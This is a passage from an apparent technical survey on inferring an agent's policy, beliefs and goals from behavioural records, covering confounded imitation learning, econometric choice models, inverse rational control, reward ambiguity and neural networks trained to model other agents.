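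The correct update depends on the causal order. If someone waited for the learner to choose a box and then always put the prize in it, the learner's action would determine where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an imitator must know the reasons behind the expert's actions, or at least have a model of what might have influenced them.

The same problem can affect a language model when a conversation includes its own earlier text. If it guesses what is on a menu, it may later treat the guess as information about the menu. The effect is small when the user's messages reveal most of what matters. It could be larger if the model's output entered its training data, because retraining would reinforce its errors.

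Training can teach a model to make the right update if an expert is available. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden variable then shows what they would have done in the same situation. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, and the exchange continues from the model's own action.

Recordings alone can't provide this training. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording might contain the learner's action, but the hidden variable may have been different when the expert took it. Even a collection containing every possible sequence would have this problem, so the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build these assumptions into the training.

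### Using history as an instrument

Shao and colleagues propose one set of assumptions that works with recordings alone. They separate two kinds of confounder, which they illustrate with airline tickets. Pricing experts know about the first kind, such as seasonal demand and special events, but the dataset omits it. The second kind, such as fluctuating operating costs, also affects the final price, but it is missing from the dataset and unknown to the experts when they set their profit margin.

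These two kinds of hidden variable call for different treatment. The imitator should try to infer the seasonal demand, because the expert responds to it. It should remove the effect of the operating costs, which are not part of the expert's policy. In the framework, the recorded action is

aₜ = π(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where s is the visible state, u is what only the expert sees, and e is noise that neither of them sees. This noise also affects the state, so a simple regression of actions on states gives a biased answer.

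Suppose the expert's chosen action always equals the state, and earlier events put the state at 0 or 10 with equal probability. A shock then adds 5 to both the state and the recorded action, or subtracts 5 from both, with equal probability. The four possible results are:

| State before the shock | Shock | State | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 0 | +5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
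| 10 | +5 | 15 | 20 |

The average action is −10 when the state is −5, 5 when it is 5, and 20 when it is 15, so the action seems to rise by 1.5 for each unit of the state. But the expert's real response is 1. If we group the rows by the state before the shock, the shocks cancel within each group. The average state and the average action are both 0 in the first group and both 10 in the second, so the slope between the groups is 1.

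Here the earlier state serves as an instrument. An instrument must be independent of the hidden noise, help predict the current state, and affect the action only through that state. Shao and colleagues use the part of the history that ended k steps ago as their instrument.

Two assumptions make this possible. Noise at one step must be independent of noise k steps earlier, and the noise must simply add to the action. The imitator's policy π̂ must then satisfy

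E[aₜ − π̂(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Among records with the same older history, the policy's actions must on average equal the recorded actions. The imitator can't recover u exactly, so the goal is the best estimate of the expert's action given the full visible history. The argument also assumes that the expert responds to the current situation and doesn't use the older history directly. An expert with hidden memory might violate this assumption.

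Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the last k steps and the next action from the older history. It then trains a policy to predict the generated actions from the generated histories. Shao and colleagues prove that, over T steps, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

T² × (cεν + 2δ)

where ε is the remaining error in the averages, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the distribution of the noise, and δ measures how poorly the history reveals what the expert knew. More data can reduce ε but not δ, so the bound doesn't shrink to zero unless the history reveals the expert's information.

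They tested the method on a simplified ticket-pricing problem and three simulated robots. In the robot tasks, the experts knew a changing target speed that the dataset omitted, and noise affected both the states and the actions. Each learner received 40 trajectories of 500 steps.

DML-IL earned the most reward on all four tasks. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's private information came second, while ordinary copying did little better than acting at random on the ticket task. Adding the full history to ordinary copying didn't help there, because it still learned the effects of the noise. These results support treating both kinds of confounder together, although the researchers built the environments to contain the kinds their method assumes.

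Performance also fell as k increased from 1 to 20, because older history is a weaker instrument. On the ticket task, where the seasonal information changed about every 30 steps, DML-IL at k = 20 lost nearly all its advantage over the second-best method. The user must supply k or an upper limit on it, and generally can't verify this value from the data. Shao and colleagues also warn that additive noise is often unrealistic in healthcare.

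### Recovering choices that depend on a hidden state

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how firms and people make decisions over time. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that many studies assume the researcher sees everything that the competing firms all know. This assumption lets the researcher estimate the probability of each choice in each situation directly, but it is often unrealistic. In two studies the paper cites, ignoring lasting differences between markets made competition seem much less harmful to profits than it was, plausibly because profitable markets attract many firms, which hides how much the firms reduce each other's profits.

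Kasahara and Shimotsu's method handles hidden differences that stay fixed. *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) allows the hidden state to change and to depend on the agent's past actions. One of its examples comes from a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager who decided each week whether to replace an engine. The record contains the mileage and the replacements, but Zurcher might also have considered the weather or the condition of the roads.

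Hu and Shum prove that records of many agents over several periods can reveal how likely each choice is in each combination of visible and hidden states, under five conditions:

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The next period depends only on the current one, and an old hidden state affects new observations only through the current hidden state or the previous observations | Direct effects of events further back, or of last week's road conditions on this week's mileage |
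| Different hidden states leave different traces in later observations, and earlier observations are informative enough to separate those traces | A continuous hidden state when every observation falls into one of a few categories |
| Each observation has a positive probability in every hidden state, and hidden states differ in how the previous observation affects the current one | Choices that a hidden state makes impossible, and hidden states that change the choice but not its link with the past |
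| Some known summary of the next observation, such as its median, always rises or always falls with the hidden state | A hidden state whose effect on that summary reverses as it increases |
| Different past hidden states lead to different probabilities for the current hidden state and observation | A hidden state that starts afresh each period and leaves no trace of its past value |

The second condition can fail in Zurcher's case. Hu and Shum use mileage to trace the hidden state, so the condition should hold if that state affects how far the bus travels. If the state affects only how much Zurcher wants to keep an engine, the mileage after a replacement contains no information about it.

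The third condition is that a certain odds ratio must differ between hidden states. The ratio is the odds of an action when the agent took it last time, divided by the odds when it didn't. In a simulated example from later slides by Hu and Shum, it is 361 in one hidden state, where the agent nearly always repeats its last action, and 1.5 in the other.

A doorkeeper who follows A fails this test even when the rings persist. The doorkeeper's response to the current input doesn't depend on the last action, so the ratio is 1 for both rings and silences. Hu and Shum's proof therefore doesn't apply, but as we saw, an observer who knows how the rings persist can still distinguish A from B. Their conditions are sufficient for recovering the policy, but not always necessary.

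The fourth condition gives the hidden states consistent labels. Without it, the observer could recover the choice probabilities for each hidden state but couldn't match the states from one period to the next. If the hidden state never changes, this matching isn't needed.

The proof separates the hidden states with eigenvalues and eigenvectors, as in the earlier calculation with short and long rings. Hu and Shum (2012) state in the published version that the method needs five consecutive periods, or four if the agent and environment follow the same rules throughout.

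Even when the conditions hold, the estimates can be very imprecise. Hu and Shum ran 200 simulations, each with a sample of 50,000 and two hidden states. For one transition probability, the average estimate was 0.045 when the state was hidden and 0.048 when it was visible. The standard error was 0.002 when the state was visible but 0.075 when it was hidden, which is larger than the estimate.

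## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

The tables, controllers and programs in earlier sections are mostly behavioural models, which predict an agent's actions without ascribing goals or beliefs to it. A goal-based model derives the agent's actions from its goals and beliefs.

Suppose a doorkeeper gains 1 by opening the door to a caller and loses c, in wasted heat, by opening it to nobody. If the doorkeeper thinks a caller is there with probability b, opening is worth b − c(1 − b), which is positive when

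b > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the doorkeeper should open the door whenever a caller is more likely than not to be there. The observer can describe this doorkeeper with c and a few numbers for its beliefs about how often callers come, how long they wait and how reliably they ring. These numbers determine the best action after every history, while a full table needs a separate entry for each history.

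A goal-based model can therefore make forecasts for histories that the record doesn't contain. Policy C matches A except that the doorkeeper always waits after two rings in a row. A doorkeeper who wants to let callers in has no reason to do this, since a second ring doesn't make a caller less likely. An observer who assumes this goal can rule out C without ever having seen a double ring. But if the doorkeeper dislikes impatient callers, C may be the true policy, and a record without double rings won't reveal the mistake.

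### Agents and devices

An observer can infer whether a goal helps to explain a system's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which optimises a function. They take the distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and give three examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays Go may only react to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

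To make this precise, they build two Bayes mixtures. M_d averages the predictions of many devices, and M_g averages those of agents with different goals. If the observer starts with even odds,

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where each M is the probability that the mixture gives to the recorded actions.

They tested this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. This gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic devices. The device mixture is a table with a row for each situation and starting counts of one, like the tables described earlier.

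The agent mixture gives equal weight to only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planning algorithm finds the best moves from every cell. The agent makes one of these moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The mixture averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

Suppose the triangle follows a zigzag corridor to a balloon in 20 steps, and each step has a single best move. The goal has prior weight 1/4, and averaging over ε gives 20 best moves a probability of 1/21, so the agent mixture gives the path a probability of about 1/84. Suppose also that the triangle meets four situations along the path, five times each, and responds to each situation in the same way every time. The device mixture gives each set of five responses a probability of 3! × 5! / 8! = 1/56, and the whole path a probability of about one in 9.8 million. The path is about 117,000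 times more probable under the agent mixture, because the device mixture estimates the response to each situation separately.

The next table shows the results for six paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit:

| What the triangle does | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
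| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the direct path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1. They are even higher for the path with the long detour, because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

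Neither mixture describes the random path well, since a policy that picks each move with probability 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both. The posterior probability of 0.92 for a device is therefore misleading, because it only compares the two mixtures with each other.

### How the answer depends on the observer

Whether a path looks like the work of an agent or a device depends on which candidate agents are considered. The path that changes direction scores 30.3 under a mixture that allows the agent to change goals, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the same path scores 92.1 and looks like the work of a device. The result also depends on the list of goals. The four goals that Orseau and colleagues use don't include avoiding walls, though they admit that it is tempting to attribute this goal to the wall-following triangle.

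The prior over devices can also change the answer. If it covers all programs and favours short ones, it includes programs that contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes k bits to write, M_d is at least 2^(−k) × M_g, so the odds in favour of an agent never exceed 2^k, however long the record is.

A prior that also penalises slow programs largely removes this limit, because planning takes time. But it creates the opposite problem: almost everything may then look like an agent, because the agent mixture is not penalised for the time its planning takes. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a stronger penalty on complicated goals, though the observer must choose this penalty too. They regard the resulting probability as subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power as well as on the system.

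An observer who only wants forecasts can average the two mixtures with equal weight instead of choosing between them. This adds at most one bit of total prediction error compared with using the better one from the start.

### Rational agents with mistaken beliefs

The agents in the grid know where everything is, so a detour can only be a slip. A real agent might take a detour because its map is wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) allows for this by assuming that an agent acts rationally according to its own model of the task, which may be mistaken. The observer knows the structure of the task and sees all the agent's observations and actions, but doesn't know what probabilities the agent assumes or how much it values each outcome.

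They estimate these unknowns by expectation-maximisation, with the agent's belief as the hidden variable:

1. Guess the agent's assumptions and values, and compute a nearly optimal policy for an agent that has them.
2. Compute the probability of each possible belief at each step, given the record.
3. Adjust the assumptions and values to make the record and these beliefs more probable, then repeat from the first step.

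The test used a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether food is there. The animal gains 1 for food and 0.2 for resting between the boxes, and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of travel.

In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal assumes 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving the colour aside, five steps after emptying the box the animal puts the probability of food at 0.55, when it is actually 0.50. After a long absence, its estimate is 0.67, when the true probability is 0.75. An observer who assumed that the animal knew the true rates might wrongly attribute its early returns to a low penalty for opening boxes.

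The method approximately recovered the animal's assumptions and values from 5,000 steps. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the original did, but it also had a higher cost of opening a box. These errors largely cancelled out, so the two animals had similar action frequencies and similar waiting times between openings. A close match in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred beliefs are accurate.

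In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) extended the approach to continuous movement. Solving a new planning problem for every guess about the agent's assumptions and values would take too long, so they first trained a neural network to act well under any combination of them. They then searched for the combination that best explained the record. In their test, a simulated agent steered towards a "firefly" that flashed briefly, with only noisy information about its own motion. In a one-dimensional version of the task, nearly all the true parameters fell within the method's 95% confidence intervals.

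This method also works when the observer can't see what the agent sees, by filling in the agent's most probable observations. As with hidden actions, treating the most probable sequence as the true one can mislead the observer when the noise is large.

In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) instead track a probability distribution over the agent's beliefs. Their observer sees only how a body or machine moves, not the agent's sensory observations, beliefs or control signals (such as muscle activations).

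The simulations covered four tasks, with 100 sets of parameters per task and 50 movements per set. The parameters were two costs and the amounts of noise in the agent's movements and senses. The table compares the method's typical error with that of a method that doesn't model the agent's limited perception. An error of 1 means an estimate is off by as much as the true value.

| Task | Median relative error with a model of perception | Without |
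|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Another experiment shows why the model of perception matters. An agent has to reach a target in a dark room, but it can judge its position well only near a light. It goes to the light first and then to the target. It might do this to find out where it is, or because it likes the light. In the simulation, the agent had poor vision and no liking for light, and the method of Straub and colleagues inferred both correctly. The simpler method attributed the detour to a desire to be on the lit side of the room.

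The observer must still know the general form of the dynamics and the noise. The method also approximates each belief by a single bell curve, so it would probably do badly with an agent that thinks it could be in either of two distant places.

### Beliefs without the assumption of rationality

All these methods assume that the agent plans well given what it believes. INTERPOLE, a method that Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021) introduce in *Explaining by Imitating*, drops this assumption. It has two parts. The first is a rule for updating beliefs, which may differ from the correct one. The second assigns each action a a point μₐ in the space of beliefs, and makes an action more likely when the current belief b is closer to its point:

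π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η × |b − μₐ|²)

A larger η makes the choice more predictable. The boundary between two actions lies halfway between their points.

For example, suppose a doorkeeper's point for opening is a 90% belief that a caller is there, the point for waiting is a 10% belief, and η = 2. The doorkeeper then opens with probability 0.5 at a 50% belief and 0.78 at a 70% belief. The model doesn't need a reward to explain where these points are.

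Hüyük and colleagues applied INTERPOLE to the records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study. The patients had visits every six months, and at each visit the doctor decided whether to order an MRI scan. The model represents the doctor's beliefs as probabilities that the patient has normal functioning, mild impairment or dementia.

They used the inferred beliefs to audit individual decisions. For 6.5% of patients, a late scan immediately made the doctor almost certain that the patient had deteriorated, which suggests that the doctor should have ordered it earlier. They also estimated that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. All nine clinicians they consulted preferred the sequence of inferred beliefs to the raw medical history, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function as a description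 of the policy.

These audits are only as reliable as the model. On a standard measure of how well a model separates visits with a scan from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, INTERPOLE scored 0.60 and a recurrent neural network scored 0.61. The belief model is therefore almost as accurate as the network, but neither predicts the doctors' decisions well. Some of the decisions that look late or unnecessary may reflect information the doctor had that is missing from the record.

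The true beliefs of the doctors in the study are unknown, so Hüyük and colleagues also tested INTERPOLE on simulated doctors. In one simulation, the doctor overestimates how reliable a negative test result is, and declares a patient healthy when about 90% sure. INTERPOLE recovered this threshold. A method that first learned the test's true reliability, and assumed that the doctor knew it, estimated the threshold at about 70%.

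Suppose a doctor thinks that each negative result triples the odds that a patient is healthy. Two negative results then move the doctor from even odds to a 90% belief. If each result actually multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the two results justify only a 69% belief. An observer who assumes the doctor knows the true figure will conclude that the doctor is careless, when the doctor's actual mistake is trusting the test too much.

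### Choosing what to fix and what to infer

The methods so far differ mainly in which features of the agent they assume and which they infer. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses this difference to put them in a common framework. A planner turns a description of an agent, which can include goals, beliefs and biases, into behaviour. An inverse planner takes observed behaviour and the features the observer has chosen to fix, and infers the rest. Running the planner on the completed description then gives the best imitation of the agent that this kind of description allows.

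Standard inverse reinforcement learning fixes perfect rationality and infers the reward. An observer can also do the reverse by fixing the reward the agent ought to pursue and measuring how the agent falls short. Jarrett and colleagues give an example with three measures:

- **Flexibility:** how readily the agent departs from its default actions in order to gain more.
- **Optimism:** how far the agent's picture of the world leans towards outcomes that favour it.
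- **Adaptivity:** how easily the agent accepts surprising changes in its beliefs.

In one simulation, doctors can keep testing a patient or stop and make a diagnosis. Each test is right 70% of the time. The reward is 10 for a correct diagnosis, −36 for a wrong one, and −1 for each test. If the patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy at the start, the probability of illness is 84% after two positive results and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for three. A doctor who is too optimistic about the tests stops after two, and so does one with low adaptivity, who judges the evidence correctly but needs less of it to stop.

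Standard inverse reinforcement learning explains both biased doctors' behaviour the same way, by inferring that they mind being wrong less than they do. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but the method estimates 2.7 for the optimistic doctor and 2.6 for the other, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the reward at its true value and inferred the biases from 1,000 simulated patients, they could tell the two doctors apart.

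These inferences depend heavily on the reward being fixed. If it were unknown, a third explanation for the same early diagnoses would be a perfectly rational doctor who fears mistakes less. Jarrett and colleagues leave open how much of such a description can be identified from behaviour, and present their results as descriptions of behaviour "as if" the agent had these biases.

On the Alzheimer's data, they found doctors less optimistic about patients who were women, were over 75 or carried a genetic risk factor. Their measure of optimism starts at zero, which is neutral. It was 0.26 for all patients together and below 0.002 for each of these groups. They also rank the three groups by optimism, but the differences between them are too small to mean much in practice.

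### Inferring goals from partial records

A goal can also help fill gaps in the record, because it makes some hidden steps more likely than others. Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as reaching a safe place or making a move. A standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, chooses the weights so that the model's average total for each feature matches the record. If some steps are hidden, the recorded totals are incomplete, and a feature that occurs only in hidden steps gets no weight. Bogert and colleagues use the current weights to estimate what happened in the gaps, add the expected features to the recorded totals, fit the weights again, and repeat.

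In the first test, a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 12 sectors, some covered by forest. When the forest cover was the same on every journey, the method needed at most 50 five-step journeys to learn a reward that led to the fugitive's true policy. A method that ignored the gaps still had a clear error. An earlier method for hidden states also succeeded, but it couldn't handle forest cover that changed from one journey to the next.

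The second test used a person sorting 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip would damage. The cameras couldn't record how hard the person gripped, but they did record how long each movement took, and gentle movements are slower on average. A robot arm then sorted the balls using the reward that each method had inferred from a single demonstration:

| Method | Sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
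|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hidden grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Earlier method for hidden states | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Bogert and colleagues | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Sees the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The robot that learned without seeing the grip did as well as the one that saw it, but the two inferred rewards were quite different. With the grip visible, gentle handling had a weight of 0.50 for each kind of clay ball. With the grip hidden, the weights were 0.37 for one kind and 0.01 for the other. Under both rewards, the best policy was to handle all the clay balls gently, so the robot learned the right policy even though the reward was uncertain.

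Sometimes the observer has only a summary of what the agent did. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inference of Strategic Behavior based on Incomplete Observation Data*, study an agent that starts at the edge of a grid and tries to reach the centre through "soft walls" that slow it down. The observer knows only where the agent started and how many steps it took, and wants to infer how much each type of wall hinders it. They compare three ways to evaluate a candidate reward:

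1. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that could have produced the summary.
2. Simulate many paths under the best policy for that reward, and average the probability that each would produce the summary.
3. Simulate summaries and check how often they come close to the real ones. This is called approximate Bayesian computation, and it doesn't require a formula for the likelihood.

All three recovered the effects of the walls about equally well on small grids. The first became too slow on larger grids, while the other two still worked.

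They also applied the third method to data from people searching for an item in a computer menu, and inferred that each eye fixation lasts about 260 milliseconds. They were less sure how often people remember the menu's layout, partly because longer fixations and better memory have opposite effects on search time. The posterior shows this as a correlation between fixation length and memory, which a single best estimate would not show.

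### One policy, many goals

The different rewards in the ball-sorting test are a mild case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. If the planner, which turns the reward into a policy, is unknown, any reward fits any policy (discussed in the first section). If two planner-reward pairs produce the same policy, the record can't change the odds between them.

An observer can be nearly certain of an agent's policy and still be unsure of its goal. For example, an observer may watch a doorkeeper until policy A has probability 0.999. Policy A could come from a doorkeeper who likes callers and plans well, or from one who dislikes callers and plans perversely. If these two explanations started out equally probable, they remain so, because they predict the same actions.

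A natural reply is that the perverse doorkeeper is a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem, and give three very simple pairs that fit any deterministic policy π:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |
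| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other |

A program for any planner and reward that together produce the policy becomes a program for the policy with a few extra bits to run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table add only a few bits to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person, with sensible goals and particular biases, is likely to be longer. Reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward adds very little to its length.

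This argument depends on a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short. It is consistent with the earlier observation that "it wants to win at Go" is a short description of a Go program. If the shortest program for the policy plans how to win, the first planner in the table contains that program. The pair is still simple, but it treats the desire to win as part of the planner and assigns the agent no goals.

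An observer who only wants to predict the doorkeeper's behaviour doesn't need to know whether it likes callers or perversely lets in callers it dislikes, because it behaves identically in every building either way. But an observer who wants to help the doorkeeper does need to know. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

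Other confusions do affect forecasts. An observer who has seen only part of a policy needs the agent's goal to predict the rest, and a planner that ignores its reward does not help with that prediction.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the reward or planner that it cannot get from observation. They think people already share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

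### What the right assumptions can recover

Recent work asks how much an observer can learn once it makes such assumptions. Kang sets out the result for an agent whose planner, discount factor and dynamics are all known. The agent chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. Even then, the observer can't distinguish a reward r from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

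where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so its choices don't change. This is the only ambiguity left. It can still affect forecasts in a new environment, because the bonus and the repayment may no longer balance if the dynamics change.

Assuming the reward of one action in every state removes this ambiguity. Suppose waiting always earns zero. If V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s, the model of choice implies

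V(s) = γ × E[V(s′) | s, wait] − ln π(wait | s)

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(s′) | s, a]

The first equation is linear in V, so the observer can solve it once the policy is known. The second equation then gives the reward of every other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this structure in a practical method that first infers the policy with an ordinary classifier, then recovers the reward by solving a linear equation.

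For a doorkeeper who follows policy A, the bell doesn't depend on the door, so the future terms cancel. Opening has a value of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 after a ring and −2.2 after silence. But suppose the doorkeeper always tries to take the better action and makes a mistake 10% of the time. Then any positive value for opening after a ring would produce the same behaviour, and 2.2 measures only how often the doorkeeper makes mistakes. The 2025 paper acknowledges this limit. If the assumed model of choice is wrong, the method still gives a definite reward, which may differ from the agent's actual reward.

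Another option is to learn about the planner from cases where the goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a model to predict the reward from it. An agency could pay some doorkeepers to let people in and others to keep them out, and record what each group does. This answers the objection by using information from outside the record. It assumes that agents pursue their own unknown goals in much the same way as the goals in the training tasks.

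Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict its behaviour in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that always takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its internal model of the world. The observer sees the system's actions and rewards, and the model correctly predicts the effects of those actions in the setting where the observer watches the system. The observer lacks only the model's predictions for other settings.

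In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure affects how well each works. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is naturally at a level labelled 1. Among these patients, the first treatment succeeds half the time and the second always does. The system then has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at level 1.

For the 40% who would have been at that level anyway, the second treatment has an advantage of 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level, so the system's model could give the second treatment any advantage from −0.6 to 0.6 in that group. The total advantage could therefore be negative or positive, anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

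The forecast becomes certain if enough of the new situation resembles the old one. If a share q of patients were naturally at level 1, with the same success rates, the observer could be sure that the system would choose the second treatment when

0.5q > 1 − q

which means that q must exceed two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and show that it is exact. Whenever the condition fails for an action, some internal model that fits all the observed behaviour makes that action optimal.

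They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether such a system's internal model represents its decisions as fair or harmful. The bounds apply to an observer who only watches, and one who can put the system in new situations can learn more about its internal model, as a later section explains.

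## Neural networks that infer another agent's policy during play

Most of the methods so far start from scratch with each new agent. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's sampler, for example, ran for 5,000 rounds to infer a single controller. A player in the middle of a game may not have time for this. The alternative is to train a neural network on many agents in advance, until it can infer a new agent's policy in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over every later use.

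### Learning to do what Bayes' rule does

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training as a loop. Applied to agents, it has four steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Pick an agent at random from the training population.
3. Let the agent act, and have the network forecast each action from what came before.
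4. Adjust the network's weights so that it would have given the agent's actual actions a higher probability.

Suppose half of the training doorkeepers follow policy A and half follow policy B. Of 1,000 who hear a ring at the first step, 450 following A and 250 following B open the door. If the bell rings again, 405 of those 450 and 125 of those 250 open it again. For a doorkeeper who opened the first time, the forecast of opening again with the lowest average error is therefore 530/700, or about 0.76. This equals the Bayes mixture's prediction, although the network was given neither Bayes' rule nor a description of either policy.

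In general, the network's average error exceeds that of the Bayes mixture ξ by the KL divergence between the two, which is zero only if they make the same predictions. The network therefore approaches the mixture if it is large enough and training converges. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already described this approach as a way to turn a hard inference problem into a regression problem.

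The same training works for an observer with a partial record, as long as the trainer can see the missing part. Suppose the network receives the rings and the readings of a door sensor that is right 80% of the time, and must forecast the doorkeeper's true actions. After a ring and an "open" reading, its best forecast for the next ring is 0.74, compared with 0.76 after a visible opening. The network can learn this forecast from examples, so the trainer doesn't need a formula for the sensor's errors.

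### The training population as a prior

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) compared such a network, ToMnet, with the exact calculation. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do.

In the simplest test, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with a starting count of α for each action, and trained separate networks on populations with different values of α. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent has one favourite action. When α is 3, most agents vary their actions much more. After seeing an agent move left once, an exact observer would forecast another move to the left with probability

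(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

which is 0.96 for the first population and 0.25 for the second. ToMnet's forecasts closely matched the exact ones, so each network had in effect learned its training population as a prior.

A network that met agents from a population it hadn't been trained on made the same errors as an exact observer with the wrong prior would. Training on a mixture of populations helped, because the network then also learned to infer which population an agent came from.

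If the training population included nothing like the new agent, the network is like an observer whose candidate policies leave out the true one. For a doorkeeper who always waits after a ring and always opens after silence, a network trained on A and B will at best settle on B. It could do worse, because it is trained only on records that the training agents produce, and its forecasts after very unusual records may not follow Bayes' rule.

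Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, then tested them on coins whose probability was always 0.2 or 0.8. After three heads and two tails, the correct forecast for heads is 0.68 for the test coins, but 0.57 for the training coins. The researchers tried to adapt the networks by putting a specially chosen sequence before each record of flips. This wasn't enough, because no sequence can make the network forecast as if 0.2 and 0.8 were the only possible values. Training the weights further did succeed.

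### Training on what the other agent saw

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for a player who can't see the other agent's observations and may not see its actions. The method, LIAM, has an encoder and a decoder. At each step, the encoder reads the player's own observations and actions so far and produces a short list of numbers, z. The decoder then tries to work out from z what the other agent observed and did. Training minimises the average of

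(predicted observation − true observation)² − log P(true action | z)

The other agent's true observations and actions appear only in this formula, as training targets. During play, the player keeps the encoder, drops the decoder, and chooses its moves using z and its latest observation.

In one of the three test games, each of two agents must reach the landmark of its own colour but can see only the other agent's colour. They can exchange messages, so the player can work out its colour by watching how its partner reacts. After ten steps, LIAM identified both the player's colour and the partner's current action more than 90% of the time. In one episode, a red player first concluded that it was blue and headed for the blue landmark, then corrected itself after sending several different messages.

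In all three games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of a player that could see the other agent's observations and actions during play than to those of a player without an agent model. When Papoudakis and colleagues trained the decoder to predict the player's own data instead, that version earned the lowest rewards of any they tried in the landmark game. Training on the other agent's data therefore helped, even though the player never saw that data during play.

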